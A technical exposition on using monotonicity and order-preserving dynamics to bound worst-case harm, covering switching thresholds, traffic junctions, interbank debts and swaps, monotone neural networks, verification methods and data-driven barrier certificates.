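The frustration index counts weak and strong links equally, so it is a poor guide to the size of such errors. In the testosterone example, the index is 1 for both versions, but the cut adds no error in one and makes the bound nearly five times too high in the other. For a safety bound, the analyst needs to know how much the conflicting effects can change each rate.

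If she can bound the total size of the effects that the model leaves out, she can still prove a bound on the harm. Suppose unlisted effects could add at most 0.1 kg per day to each pond. She can treat this as extra inflow, which raises the long-run limits from (7.5, 12.5) to (8.25, 13.75) and the bound on the harm 5x₁ + x₂ from 50 to 55. This bound holds by the earlier comparison theorem, whatever the signs of the unlisted effects. The 0.1 kg limit has to come from measurements or physical constraints, because a signed graph doesn't show the size of missing effects.

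## Thresholds, switching and shared capacity

The feedback effects in the previous section change gradually with the state. Many systems also contain thresholds, where a small rise in one variable changes how the others evolve. Some thresholds preserve the order between states and only make the bound jump, while others reverse that order.

### One check of a leak

Suppose a leak raises the water level in a basement by 1 unit an hour, but if the level at the start is 10 or more, a seal fails and the water rises by 3 units an hour instead. After eight hours, a start just below 10 ends just under 18, while a start of 10 ends at 34. Higher starts still lead to higher levels, so a simulation from the highest permitted start gives a correct bound. But the bound jumps by 16 when the highest permitted start reaches 10. If the gauge reads 9.8 and might be wrong by half a unit, the analyst has to assume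 the seal fails. Tipping points cause a similar jump in the long run, as in the earlier system where starts of 0.99 and 1.01 converge to 0 and 10.

Suppose the threshold triggers a protective response. An inspector checks the basement once, at the start. If the level is at least 10, she sends a crew that stops the leak and drains 2 units an hour. If the level starts at 9, nobody comes and it reaches 17 after eight hours. If it starts at 10, the crew comes and the basement is empty after five hours. An analyst who knows that the level starts at no more than 10 and simulates only from 10 would predict an empty basement, but the worst case is a start just below 10, which leads to a level just under 18.

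The analyst can fix this by bounding each branch separately, because each preserves the order by itself. With a cap of 20, the highest starting value without a crew ends just under 18 after eight hours, and the highest with a crew ends at 4, so the bound is 18. For any cap C of 10 or more, the eight-hour bound is the larger of 18 and C − 16, so the branch with a crew determines it only when C is above 34.

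The reversal depends on how the switch works. The next table compares the single check with two other rules. Under one, the inspector checks every hour and the crew works only during hours that begin with a level of at least 10. Under the other, the crew works whenever the level is at least 10.

| Starting level | After 8 hours, one check | After 8 hours, hourly checks | After 8 hours, continuous switch |
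| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

When the switch acts continuously on a single variable, a basement that starts higher never ends lower, even if the rate jumps from +1 to −2. As in the earlier crossing argument, a lower trajectory would have to meet a higher one before overtaking it. From then on, both basements would follow the same rule from the same level, so they would stay equal. In the table, all three higher starts merge at 10.

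With a single check, this argument fails because the level alone no longer determines what happens next. Two basements can both hold 10 units after an hour, one with a crew and one without. A latched switch has the same effect. Suppose a pump switches on when the level reaches 10 units and runs until the basement is empty. After one hour, a basement that started at 9 units holds 10, while one that started at 10 holds 8. The state now includes both the level and whether the pump is running.

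A bound can hold even when the dynamics don't preserve order. If the level starts at or below 10, the latched pump keeps it there. Hourly checks keep it at or below 11, because a level below 10 rises by at most 1 before the next check and a level of 10 or more falls. The analyst can prove both limits without comparing trajectories.

### Switches that depend on several variables

A continuous switch can reverse the order if it depends on more than one variable. Suppose two ponds hold x₁ and x₂ kilograms of a pollutant, and a plant removes 1 kg a day from pond 1 whenever the total is at least 10 kg. Nothing else adds or removes pollutant. If the ponds start at (5, 4), pond 1 stays at 5 kg. If they start at the higher state (5, 6), pond 1 falls to 4 kg after a day. A simulation from the higher state therefore understates the worst case for pond 1.

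O'Donoghue, Mason and Middleton (2012), in *On the Kamke-Müller conditions, monotonicity and continuity for bi-modal piecewise-smooth systems*, give a test for such systems. The rates of change are f(x) where a switching quantity φ(x) is negative, and g(x) where it is positive. Both f and g must satisfy the Kamke condition. The test then looks at every state on the boundary φ = 0 and asks, for each variable i, how the *other* variables affect φ:

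- If raising the others never lowers φ, the rate of variable i may only jump upward from f to g, so fᵢ ≤ gᵢ.
- If raising the others never raises φ, then fᵢ ≥ gᵢ.
- If raising some of the others raises φ and raising some lowers it, the rates must agree, so fᵢ = gᵢ.

This follows from the Kamke condition, which requires that the rate of variable i not fall when another variable rises and xᵢ stays the same. If raising xⱼ moves the system from f to g, then gᵢ ≥ fᵢ, and if raising xₖ moves it from g to f, then fᵢ ≥ gᵢ. When both are possible, fᵢ and gᵢ must be equal.

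When the threshold is on a total, raising any variable raises φ, so the rates may jump upward but not downward. An accident that releases more pollutant once the total reaches 10 kg passes the test, but the treatment plant fails it. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that φ depends on at least two variables. If it depends only on x₁, then by the same reasoning the rate of x₁ may jump in either direction, as in the basement, but the other rates may still only jump upward as x₁ crosses the threshold.

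O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that monotonicity is equivalent to continuity for one class of systems. In this class, φ rises with at least two variables and falls with at least two others at every state on the boundary, so there must be at least four variables. Setting aside any variable i still leaves at least one that raises φ and one that lowers it, so monotonicity requires fᵢ = gᵢ for every i. For example, a pump that switches on at full power when two upper ponds together hold more than two lower ones makes the system non-monotone, whichever ponds it fills or drains.

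A pump whose power rises gradually from zero may preserve the order if the system also satisfies the Kamke condition while the pump is running. In a four-variable example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, the second mode applies when x₂ + x₄ − x₁ − x₃ is positive, and it adds half of that quantity to every variable's rate of change. This weakens some of the positive links from 1 to 0.5 but makes none negative, so the system is monotone. Each mode is also stable by itself, and O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, for linear systems of this kind, the switched system is then stable too.

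Passing the test is necessary for monotonicity, but it may not be sufficient when the rates jump. One difficulty is that a jump can allow several futures from the same starting state. If a level falls by 1 an hour when it is below 10 and rises by 1 an hour when it is above 10, a level that starts at exactly 10 can either rise or fall. For a safety bound, the analyst should assume that it rises.

When a protective switch fails the test, she can replace it with a monotone model that never underestimates a rate. For the treatment plant, this model includes the removal only when pond 1 alone holds at least 10 kg, which guarantees that the total is high enough. The model gives the correct worst case of 5 kg for pond 1 when it starts from (5, 6).

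### Cars that block each other

Shared capacity can reverse an effect without a protective response. Suppose 100 cars a minute want to leave a road, 90 of them for exit A and 10 for exit B. If exit B is nearly full, cars waiting to enter it block the cars behind them, including those bound for A. *A Benchmark Problem in Transportation Networks* (2018) calls this the first-in-first-out (FIFO) property. Under a full FIFO rule, the number of cars that leave the road per minute is

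min(d, s_A/0.9, s_B/0.1),

where d is the number that want to leave and s_A and s_B are the numbers that the exits can accept. With ample room in both exits, A receives 90 cars. If B can accept only 2, the whole flow falls to 20, and A receives 18. More cars on B therefore mean fewer cars on A.

No orthant order makes this junction monotone. More cars on the incoming road mean more on each exit, and congestion on either exit holds cars back on the incoming road, so the incoming road must have the same label as both exits. But the exits must have opposite labels, because congestion on one reduces the flow to the other.

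Coogan, Arcak and Kurzhanskiy (2015), in *Mixed Monotonicity of Partial First-In-First-Out Traffic Flow Models*, note that models are monotone if each exit limits only its own traffic. Such models are unrealistic, since researchers have observed blocking even on multilane roads, and the models also don't give a safe bound for every road. The table shows the flows in cars per minute when B can accept only 2.

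| Model | Leave the incoming road | Enter A | Enter B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full FIFO | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Independent exits | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| Safe upper model | 20 | 90 | 2 |

The model with independent exits overstates the traffic on A but understates the queue on the incoming road, because it lets 92 cars a minute leave that road instead of 20. The model in the last row uses the worse figure for each road, as in the earlier example of the pump between two sites. Simulating this last model once from the fullest state bounds every road, but the bound is pessimistic because 72 more cars enter the exits each minute than leave the incoming road.

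Coogan and colleagues use a less pessimistic method, the paired upper and lower copies from the previous section. In the upper copy, the traffic entering A depends on the congestion of B in the *lower* copy, because that is the least blocking possible. The lower copy uses the congestion of B in the upper copy. The two copies form a monotone system, and the real densities always stay between them.

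The method also covers junctions where exits share only some of the lanes. In a three-road example, the blocking affects most cars heading for the smaller exit but only a minority of those heading for the main exit. Coogan and colleagues start one copy with empty roads and the other with completely full ones, at densities of (6, 4, 2). Both copies converge to the same state, about (3.57, 2.07, 0.58) according to their equations, so the bounds become exact in the long run.

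A different order can also work. Schmitt and Lygeros (2018), in *On monotonicity of FIFO-diverging junctions*, count all the cars that will eventually use each road. In the example with 90% of the traffic bound for A, the new variables are

z₁ = x₁, z_A = x_A + 0.9x₁, z_B = x_B + 0.1x₁.

When a group of cars moves from the incoming road to the exits in these proportions, z_A doesn't change. If B blocks them, they reach A later, so z_A falls more slowly. More congestion on B therefore never lowers z_A, and the dynamics preserve the componentwise order of the new variables.

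Harm must also respect this order, so a car on the incoming road must do at least as much harm as a car does on average after taking an exit. The total number of cars meets this condition, but the number on A alone doesn't. A simulation from the fullest state still bounds x_A, because x_A is never more than z_A.

Schmitt and Lygeros's result needs a correction because their proof omits the effect of new arrivals on the variables for roads further downstream. In their model, a full entry road turns cars away. Suppose an entry road accepts 10 − x₁ cars a minute and leads to one other road, which discharges 1 car a minute. The state (6, 4) ranks above (5, 5) because it has more cars on the entry road and the same total. But (6, 4) admits 4 cars a minute and (5, 5) admits 5, so the total for (6, 4) falls behind. The proof works if the entry road has unlimited capacity and accepts every arriving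 car, as in an alternative model they mention.

Schmitt and Lygeros report that the two most important models of merging roads also break the new order. *An Exact Convex Relaxation of the Freeway Network Control Problem* (2017) explains that when a merge is already at full capacity, more cars from one road reduce the flow from the other. Controlling the merging flows, for example with traffic signals, can restore the order.

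### Debts between banks

Banks that owe each other money also share a limited resource, since each can pay only what it owns or receives. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) study how much each bank pays when all debts fall due together. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor.

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10. Bank B owes A 6 and an outside creditor 6. B has outside assets of 2, meaning assets that don't depend on other banks.

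| Outside assets of A | A pays | B pays | Outside creditor receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |

Giving A two more units raises each bank's payments by 4, because the money circulates. More outside assets never reduce any payment. The payments can be found by first assuming that every bank pays in full, then repeatedly recalculating what each can afford. With lower assets, every bank's payment is the same or lower in each round, and therefore also in the limit. A regulator who knows the lowest possible assets of each bank can calculate the losses at those levels once, and no milder shock will cause larger losses.

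The same debts can allow more than one consistent set of payments. If two banks owe each other 1 and own nothing else, they can each pay any equal amount up to 1. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), sets payments to zero when no bank has outside assets, since banks that can't borrow have no money to start the payments. Setting them to zero is also the cautious choice for a bound on losses.

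*Default Ambiguity* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2020) uses a model by Rogers and Veraart in which a defaulting bank loses part of its assets, for example to legal costs. Losses still never fall when outside assets fall, but they can jump at the threshold where a bank defaults. Suppose a defaulting bank in the example loses half of its assets. If A has 4 units of outside assets, both banks can pay in full. If A has 3.9, both default, and the outside creditor receives about 1.1 instead of 6.

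At 4 units, both banks also default in a second solution. Networks with only debts always have one solution that is best for every bank, and a clearing authority can choose it. An analyst who can't be sure the authority will choose it should use the solution with the lowest payments.

If the regulator limits only the *total* loss of outside assets, it can be hard to find the worst way to split that loss among the banks. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, cite a proof of this by Hemenway and Khanna for a related model. The analyst can still get a safe bound by assuming that every bank suffers the full loss, capped at the value of its own assets.

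### Credit default swaps

A *credit default swap* (CDS) is a contract that pays its holder if a third party, the *reference entity*, defaults. If the reference entity pays a share r of its debts, a swap with a face value of c pays c(1 − r). A swap is *naked* if the holder has lent the reference entity less than the swap covers. The holder of a naked swap gains when the reference entity does worse.

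Suppose bank R owes 10 and has outside assets of between 4 and 10. Bank H owes 5, and its only asset is a naked swap on R with a face value of 10, from a seller who can always pay. If R has 10, it pays in full, the swap pays nothing, and H's creditors lose 5. If R has 4, its own creditors lose 6, but the swap pays 6 and H's creditors lose nothing. A stress test that used only the lowest value of R's assets would show H as safe.

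With default costs, there may be no solution. In an example from Schuldenzucker and colleagues, A owes an outside creditor 1, B owes A 2, and B holds a swap on A with a face value of 6. A and B have no other assets, and a defaulting bank loses half of what it receives. If A pays in full, the swap pays nothing, so B can't pay A and A must default. If A defaults, it pays at most half of its debt, so the swap pays at least 3. B can then pay A the 2 it owes, and A can pay in full, which contradicts the assumption that it defaults.

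Without default costs, a solution always exists. In this example, A pays 6/7 of its debt, which makes the swap pay the 6/7 that A needs. The contradiction comes from combining the reversed effect with a jump at default. Settling the contracts one at a time avoids the contradiction, but A then ends up with either 2 or nothing, depending on the order.

Two banks can also hold naked swaps on each other. Suppose each owes 1 and would receive 2 if the other paid nothing. Then either one can default while the other keeps a surplus of 1, and no solution is best for both. An analyst who calculates only one of these solutions will miss the losses in the other.

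In their paper on complexity, Schuldenzucker and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with swaps has a solution is NP-complete. This matters for stress tests, which can cover more than 100 banks and may repeat the calculation thousands of times. The difficulty depends on naked swaps, which are common. In 2009, a New York insurance regulator estimated that they made up 80% of the market.

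If every holder has lent the reference entity at least as much as its swaps cover, the problem does not arise. If the seller can pay, a bank that has lent 10 and holds a swap for 10 receives 10r from the loan and 10(1 − r) from the swap, which total 10 for any r, so the bank no longer gains from a default. *Default Ambiguity* proves that without naked swaps a solution always exists, including one that is best for every bank. *Impact of Contingent Payments on Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2018) describes a similar limit for insurance, under which the policies on a payment can't cover more than the payment. By contrast, routing all contracts through a central counterparty does not guarantee that a solution exists.

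A regulator who can't ban naked swaps can still calculate a safe bound. She counts no income from them, but assumes that their sellers owe the most they could, given a lower limit on what each reference entity pays. In this model, lower payments by one bank never help another, so the smallest solution is a lower limit on payments in every solution of the real network. It gives losses of 6 for R's creditors and 5 for H's, and each figure is the correct worst case for that group. Because the two worst cases can't happen together, their sum of 11 is higher than the true maximum combined loss, which is 6.

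## Learned dynamics and harm models: enforcing and checking order

In the earlier examples, the analyst could work out the signs of the effects from known equations. Often nobody has such equations, so she trains a neural network on measurements of the system. A safety argument that uses the network then depends on three claims: the network is monotone, it fits the data, and the real system is monotone.

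She can prove the claim about the network from its weights alone. She can test the fit by comparing predictions with measurements, but a good fit is weak evidence about unmeasured states. The claim about the world needs separate support, such as a physical mechanism or experiments.

A proven bound on the network's error can replace the assumption that the real system is monotone. Let f(x) be the true next state and g(x) the network's prediction. If g is monotone and f(x) never exceeds g(x) by more than ε in any variable, then g(x) + ε is a monotone model that never underestimates, so it bounds the real system even if f isn't monotone. But no finite set of measurements proves such an ε for every state unless the analyst assumes something about how f behaves between the measured states, such as that f is monotone or that its slope is limited.

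Average accuracy can't replace ε. The usual measure, R², is the share of variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of 14% of the measurements' standard deviation, and the largest error can be many times that.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

Each layer of a standard neural network computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and the *activation* σ is a fixed function applied to each entry of Wx + b. If σ never decreases and no weight is negative, every layer is monotone, and so is the whole network. To keep the weights from being negative, programmers usually let training adjust W freely but replace each entry with its absolute value when computing the layer.

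The most common activation, ReLU, is max(0, z). Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, because chaining convex functions that never decrease gives another convex function. Such a network cannot fit harm that rises and then levels off, such as harm of 0, 1 and 1 at doses of 0, 1 and 2. The least-squares convex fit to those values is 0.17, 0.67 and 1.17, which understates the harm at dose 1 by a third.

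Older designs avoided this with S-shaped activations, which are harder to train and cap the output. The cap is hazardous in a harm model because predictions flatten out beyond the range of the data even if harm keeps rising.

Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to match any monotone function at any finite set of points if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, min(z, 0). Plain ReLU also works if all weights are zero or negative and the number of layers is even, since the reversals cancel in pairs. In the design they tested, a layer computes

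W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Raising x lowers σ(−x), and the negative weights turn this into a rise.

Three older architectures enforce the order in other ways. A *min–max network* combines planes that never slope downward:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ), with no negative weights.

Taking a maximum or minimum of monotone functions keeps them monotone, and the minimum allows shapes that aren't convex.

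A *lattice* interpolates between values θ at the corners of a box. For two inputs between 0 and 1,

f(x) = θ₀₀(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + θ₁₀x₁(1 − x₂) + θ₀₁(1 − x₁)x₂ + θ₁₁x₁x₂.

A lattice is monotone exactly when no corner has a lower value than a corner below it. The two agents with k = −0.2 from the section on harm form such a lattice once their amounts are rescaled. Its corner values are 0, 10, 10 and 0, so it is not monotone, because the top corner has a lower value than the two corners just below it. A lattice with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is more than a million for 20 inputs, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

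The *Lipschitz method* starts with a network g whose slope in each input stays between −λ and λ, and adds a linear term that outweighs any negative slope:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

The slopes of f then lie between 0 and 2λ. If λ is too small, the model can't fit a sudden rise in harm at a threshold and may understate the harm just above it.

Sartor and colleagues compared these designs on standard data sets, including the following three.

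| Architecture | Reoffending (accuracy) | Fuel economy (squared error) | Heart disease (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped activation | 69.3% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Min–max | 67.8% | 10.14 | 75% |
| Lipschitz | 69.3% | 7.58 | 90% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 7.34 | 94% |

These figures don't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy, because every method in the comparison guarantees monotonicity. The guarantee covers only some of the inputs: 4 of 13 for reoffending, 3 of 7 for fuel economy and 2 of 13 for heart disease. To use a dominating state, the analyst needs monotonicity in every variable whose value is uncertain.

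### Learning rates of change or next states

As in the earlier tests for continuous and discrete time, a network that predicts rates of change needs non-negative slopes only for the variables' effects on each other, while one that predicts the next state also needs them for each variable's effect on itself.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a layer rule that works for both next-state models and rate models. The rule marks each input 1, −1 or 0. In the first layer, a weight w becomes |w| if its input is marked 1, becomes −|w| if its input is marked −1, and stays w if its input is marked 0. In all later layers, every weight w becomes |w|. For a next-state model in the componentwise order, every input is marked 1. For a model of the rate of xᵢ, xᵢ is marked 0 and the other inputs are marked 1. The input marked 0 is different for each rate, so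 the simplest design has a separate network for each variable.

As with the two ponds, simulating the learned rates with Euler's method can still break the order if the time steps are too long.

Building models are a practical case, since a controller that plans heating needs a model in which heating warms the room. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) requires

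∂Tₖ/∂Pⱼ > 0 for all j < k,

where Tₖ is a zone's temperature at step k and Pⱼ is the heating power at an earlier step j. The design puts heating and heat losses in a separate part of the model, which makes it possible to prove the condition while a less restricted part learns the rest of the dynamics. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) extends the conditions to buildings with many zones, where warmer outside air and warmer neighbouring zones must also raise later temperatures.

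These conditions suit a bound over uncertain weather or heating. If the starting temperature is uncertain too, the bound also requires that a warmer start never lead to a cooler room later. Conditions on the inputs alone don't ensure this.

*Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) instead makes all weights in the relevant layers strictly positive. It rules out ReLU because ReLU would clip the heating and cooling outputs to non-negative values, so cooling could never lower the temperature. ReLU is also flat for negative inputs, which can break a strict inequality.

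### Differences of monotone networks

When some effects are negative, the analyst can train the difference of two monotone networks, g − h. For inputs between a lower corner a and an upper corner b, the output lies between

g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a).

This is the same pairing of upper and lower copies used for blocked traffic. It needs no search, but the bounds depend on how training splits the function. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the example 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which ranges from 0 to 1. One split gives bounds of −2 and 2, and a better one gives −1 and 1. No split can make the gap between the bounds smaller, because the gap is at least the function's total rise plus its total fall, here 1 + 1 = 2.

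Fingerhut and colleagues therefore penalise wide bounds during training. For a cooperative system of water tanks, the model trained without a penalty had an R² of 0.9999, but its bounds were 1.88 times as far apart as the sampled outputs. A small penalty removed almost all of the excess width and left R² at 0.9998. A penalty 100 times as large reduced R² to 0.86 without making the bounds any tighter relative to the outputs.

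The next table compares methods on an eight-layer network with one input. CROWN and α-CROWN are established tools that work backwards through the layers to bound the output.

| Method | Time | Width of bounds relative to sampled outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of monotone networks | 0.21 ms | 1.05 |
| CROWN | 54 ms | 1.26 |
| α-CROWN | 4,330 ms | 1.00 |

The method was much weaker for shallow networks. With two layers, its bounds were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled outputs, compared with 1.08 times for an older method applied to an ordinary network. Fingerhut and colleagues stress that their bounds apply to the network's output, not to the system the network approximates.

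### Searching a trained network for violations

Developers can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for negative slopes. This is simple, but Sartor and colleagues point out that the penalty usually applies only at the training data, so the network may not preserve the order elsewhere. The analyst then has to check the trained network.

The quickest check bounds the slopes. Consider the small network

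f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Its slope is 0 for negative x, 3 between 0 and 1, and 2 above 1, so it is monotone. A crude bound that lets each ReLU be on or off independently gives a lowest slope of −1, because it includes the impossible case in which only the second is on. The check therefore can't confirm that the function is monotone, although it would never wrongly certify one that isn't.

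*Mixed-integer programming* removes the impossible cases. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and links these variables to the input. In the example, the second unit can be on only if x exceeds 1, so the first must be on too. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses this method to verify monotonicity or find a violation, and handles smooth activations by bounding them with straight segments. A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on–off patterns. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but this can still require too much computation.

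*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses an SMT solver for the search, the kind of program that tested the security-control evaluator in the first section. The solver looks for two inputs that differ in one variable, where the higher input gets the lower output. Testing one variable at a time is enough if the inputs fill a box, because raising the variables in turn can take any state to any higher one. After each violation, the analyst can add the pair to the training data with corrected outputs, retrain and search again. Retraining alone doesn't guarantee monotonicity, so the network is certified only when a complete search finds no violation.

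Before correcting a violation, she should consider whether the true harm also violates the order. For example, a network trained on the two agents with k = −0.2 would correctly assign less harm to (10, 10) than to (0, 10). The monotone upper envelope restores the order safely by raising the output at (10, 10) to 10. Lowering the output at (0, 10) would also restore the order, but it would understate real harm.

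### Unknown functions with known signs

The analyst may know the sign of every effect but not its size or shape. In *SMT with Uninterpreted Functions and Monotonicity Constraints in Systems Biology*, Huvar and Pastva (2026) use an SMT solver to check whether any functions with the given signs agree with the observed steady states of gene networks.

Solvers handle general rules such as "for all x ≤ y, f(x) ≤ f(y)" slowly. By an earlier theorem, it is enough to impose the rule on each pair of points at which the problem evaluates f. If the values at those points respect the order, some monotone function takes those values. One such function gives every other state the highest value at any evaluated point below it, or the lowest evaluated value if there is no such point.

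The table shows how many problems each method solved within ten minutes. AEON and Bonesis are existing tools for networks of on–off variables.

| Problems | Total | General rule (better of two versions) | Pairs of points | AEON | Bonesis (default) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On–off models from the literature | 8,381 | 8,242 | 8,381 | 5,605 | 7,342 |
| Models with several levels | 465 | 0 | 465 | – | – |
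| Gene data from nerve cells | 144 | 87 | 144 | 0 | 0 |

The published on–off models have up to 853 variables and 3,499 links, and the method solved each in under two minutes. The gene data cover 308 genes and 2,570 links, with up to 76 inputs to one function, and the method took under five seconds per problem. Models with several levels took up to four minutes, though most took less than five seconds.

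Huvar and Pastva built the first two sets from existing models, so those problems always have a solution. Only about 40% of the problems from gene data have one. In the rest, no functions with the listed links and signs could produce the observed steady states. The cause could be a wrong sign, a missing link, or a wrong measurement, since the data first had to be reduced to "on" or "off". Even when there is a solution, it doesn't prove that the whole network preserves an order. The method fixes the sign of each link, but those links can still form negative feedback loops.

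An analyst could adapt the encoding to check safety by adding the condition that harm exceeds H within, say, ten steps. If the solver proved that no solution exists, harm would stay at or below H for those ten steps in every model that has the given signs and fits the observations.

### Bounds directly from samples

The analyst can also skip the model. Suppose she has noise-free samples yₖ = f(xₖ) of a monotone function f. Then for any state x,

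- f(x) is at most yₖ for every sample with xₖ ≥ x,
- f(x) is at least yₖ for every sample with xₖ ≤ x.

For each output, the lowest yₖ among the samples above x is an upper bound at x. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because this bound is itself a monotone function that fits all the data.

In the two ponds with full inflow, a start of (0, 0) reaches (3.3, 4.5) after five days, and a start of (10, 10) reaches (7.8, 12.2). Even without the equations, these two runs are enough to show that a start of (4, 6) ends between those results. A third run, from (5, 8), lowers the upper bound to (6.1, 9.7). The true result is (5.5, 8.5). A run from (3, 12) would give no upper bound, even though it starts with more pollutant in total, because pond 1 starts below 4.

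Covering the whole state space this way takes many samples. A full grid with ten levels for each of six variables has a million points. Saoud and colleagues also build their paired upper and lower models from samples, and they give deterministic and probabilistic guarantees on how much precision this loses. An experimenter who can start the real system at a dominating state and hold all disturbances at their maximum needs only one recorded run, which bounds all others for as long as the recording lasts.

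### Safety certificates from recorded runs

The analyst can extend a guarantee beyond the recording by finding a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is at most 0 at every permitted start and above 0 at every unsafe state, and that never rises from one step to the next. A system with such a function can't reach an unsafe state. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a certificate exists whenever the system is safe, but finding one normally requires the system's equations.

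Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, construct certificates from recorded runs. For each run they define an upper *dominance function*. Let t be the last time at which the recorded state is at or above x. Then

P(x) = 1/(t + 1).

P is 0 if the run is above x at arbitrarily late times, and a constant greater than 1 if the run is never above x. If x lies below the recorded state at time t, the state after x lies below the recorded state at time t + 1, because the dynamics preserve order. The last time the run is above the current state therefore moves later, and P never rises. A lower dominance function Q does the same for runs that stay below x. The certificate is a constant plus a weighted sum of these functions, and a solver finds the non-negative weights.

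For example, suppose every variable starts at 6 or less, and a state is unsafe if all variables are at least 8. Suppose also that a recorded run starts with every variable at 7 and never reaches an unsafe state. Then P is at most 1 at every permitted start and greater than 1 at every unsafe state, so P − 1 is a certificate.

Unknown disturbances require a margin around the recorded run. After t steps it is

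L_w D_w (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xᵗ⁻¹),

where D_w bounds the size of the disturbances and L_w and L_x are Lipschitz constants, which limit how strongly the next state responds to a disturbance and to the current state. The analyst has to know these constants. If L_w D_w is 0.1 and L_x is 0.9, the margin never exceeds 1. If L_x is 1.1, it reaches 116 after 50 steps, and the certificate is probably useless.

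The recordings are also finite. For verification, Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues assume that the run stays within a known distance of its last recorded state forever, which a finite recording can't show. For control, they assume that the last recorded step goes down in every variable or up in every variable, which is easier to check. Under a fixed monotone controller and without disturbances, once a run steps down in every variable, no variable rises again.

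They tested the method on two simulated systems, with two recorded runs for each:

- In a model of five species that benefit each other, every population starts between 4 and 6. The runs had 400 steps, and the solver found a certificate in 7.3 seconds.
- In a model of two connected roads, both densities start between 4 and 6. The runs had 1,000 steps, and the solver took 0.2 seconds. The resulting controller uses a constant inflow of 9 and lets 50% to 60% of the first road's outflow enter the second.

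The species result is weaker than its stated aim of keeping each species within a safe range. The unsafe set, as written, contains only states where all five populations are at most 2 or all five are at least 8, so the certificate doesn't rule out a single species falling below 2.

All four recorded runs also start in states that the tests class as unsafe. This is harmless in a simulation, but few operators would put a real system in such a state to collect data. The method doesn't require unsafe starts, as the run from 7 shows. Neither test included disturbances or measurement errors, so the Lipschitz margin remains untested. Larger problems may require too many sample points. The permitted starts in the species test fill 4⁵ = 1,024 cells of width 0.5, but with 20 species they would fill 4²⁰, or about 10¹².

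A neural network can serve as the certificate instead. Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues cite one earlier study that used monotonicity to find barrier certificates from data, a 2025 paper on neural barrier certificates by Alavi and colleagues. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that the search can be limited to monotone certificates when the system is monotone and every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. Its theorem covers a more general type of certificate, but a short argument shows why this works for the basic type:

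1. Take all states that lie at or below some state the system can reach. The dynamics keep the system inside this lower set.
2. If the system is safe, the set contains no unsafe state. Otherwise, a reachable state above that unsafe state would be unsafe too.
3. Let B be −1 inside the set and 1 outside. This B is monotone and meets all three conditions.

The network can therefore use one of the monotone architectures without excluding every valid certificate, but a network of a given size may be unable to represent a valid certificate. The theorem also assumes that the real system is monotone.

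### Noise and hidden variables

Noise can make a monotone system look non-monotone. Suppose f rises by 1 between two states, and each measurement has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher state then gets the lower reading 24% of the time. Noise also hides real violations. If f falls by 0.5 instead, the readings show a rise 36% of the time.

The analyst needs about 50 measurements at each state to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. If she tests many pairs, she also needs a stricter threshold, or chance alone will produce apparent violations. A test that finds no violation doesn't prove monotonicity, because a fall may be too small to detect or may lie between the tested states.

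For random systems, she compares tail sums. In the earlier three-state pollution chain, the chance of medium or high pollution the next day is 0.5 after a low day but only 0.4 after a medium day, which violates monotonicity. With 1,000 independent observations from each state, a standard inequality puts each estimated tail sum within 0.043 of the true value with 95% confidence, so she can usually detect a gap of 0.1. With 100 observations, the margin is 0.136, which is too wide to determine whether there is a violation.

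Noise especially distorts bounds made directly from samples, because each bound is the lowest reading from the sampled states above a given state. Suppose the true value is 10 at each of 100 sampled states and the errors are as before. The lowest reading will be about 7.5 on average, and more data will push it lower. If no error exceeds a known limit, the analyst can add that limit to the bound. Otherwise, she needs a statistical bound that accounts for picking the lowest of many readings.

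More data doesn't remove the effect of a hidden variable. Suppose a room's temperature is

15 + 0.5 × (outside temperature) + 2 × (heating).

On a day at 0 °C, the thermostat sets the heating to 2 and the room reaches 19 °C. On a day at 10 °C, the heating is off and the room reaches 20 °C. In records that omit the outside temperature, more heating goes with a colder room, although heating always warms the room.

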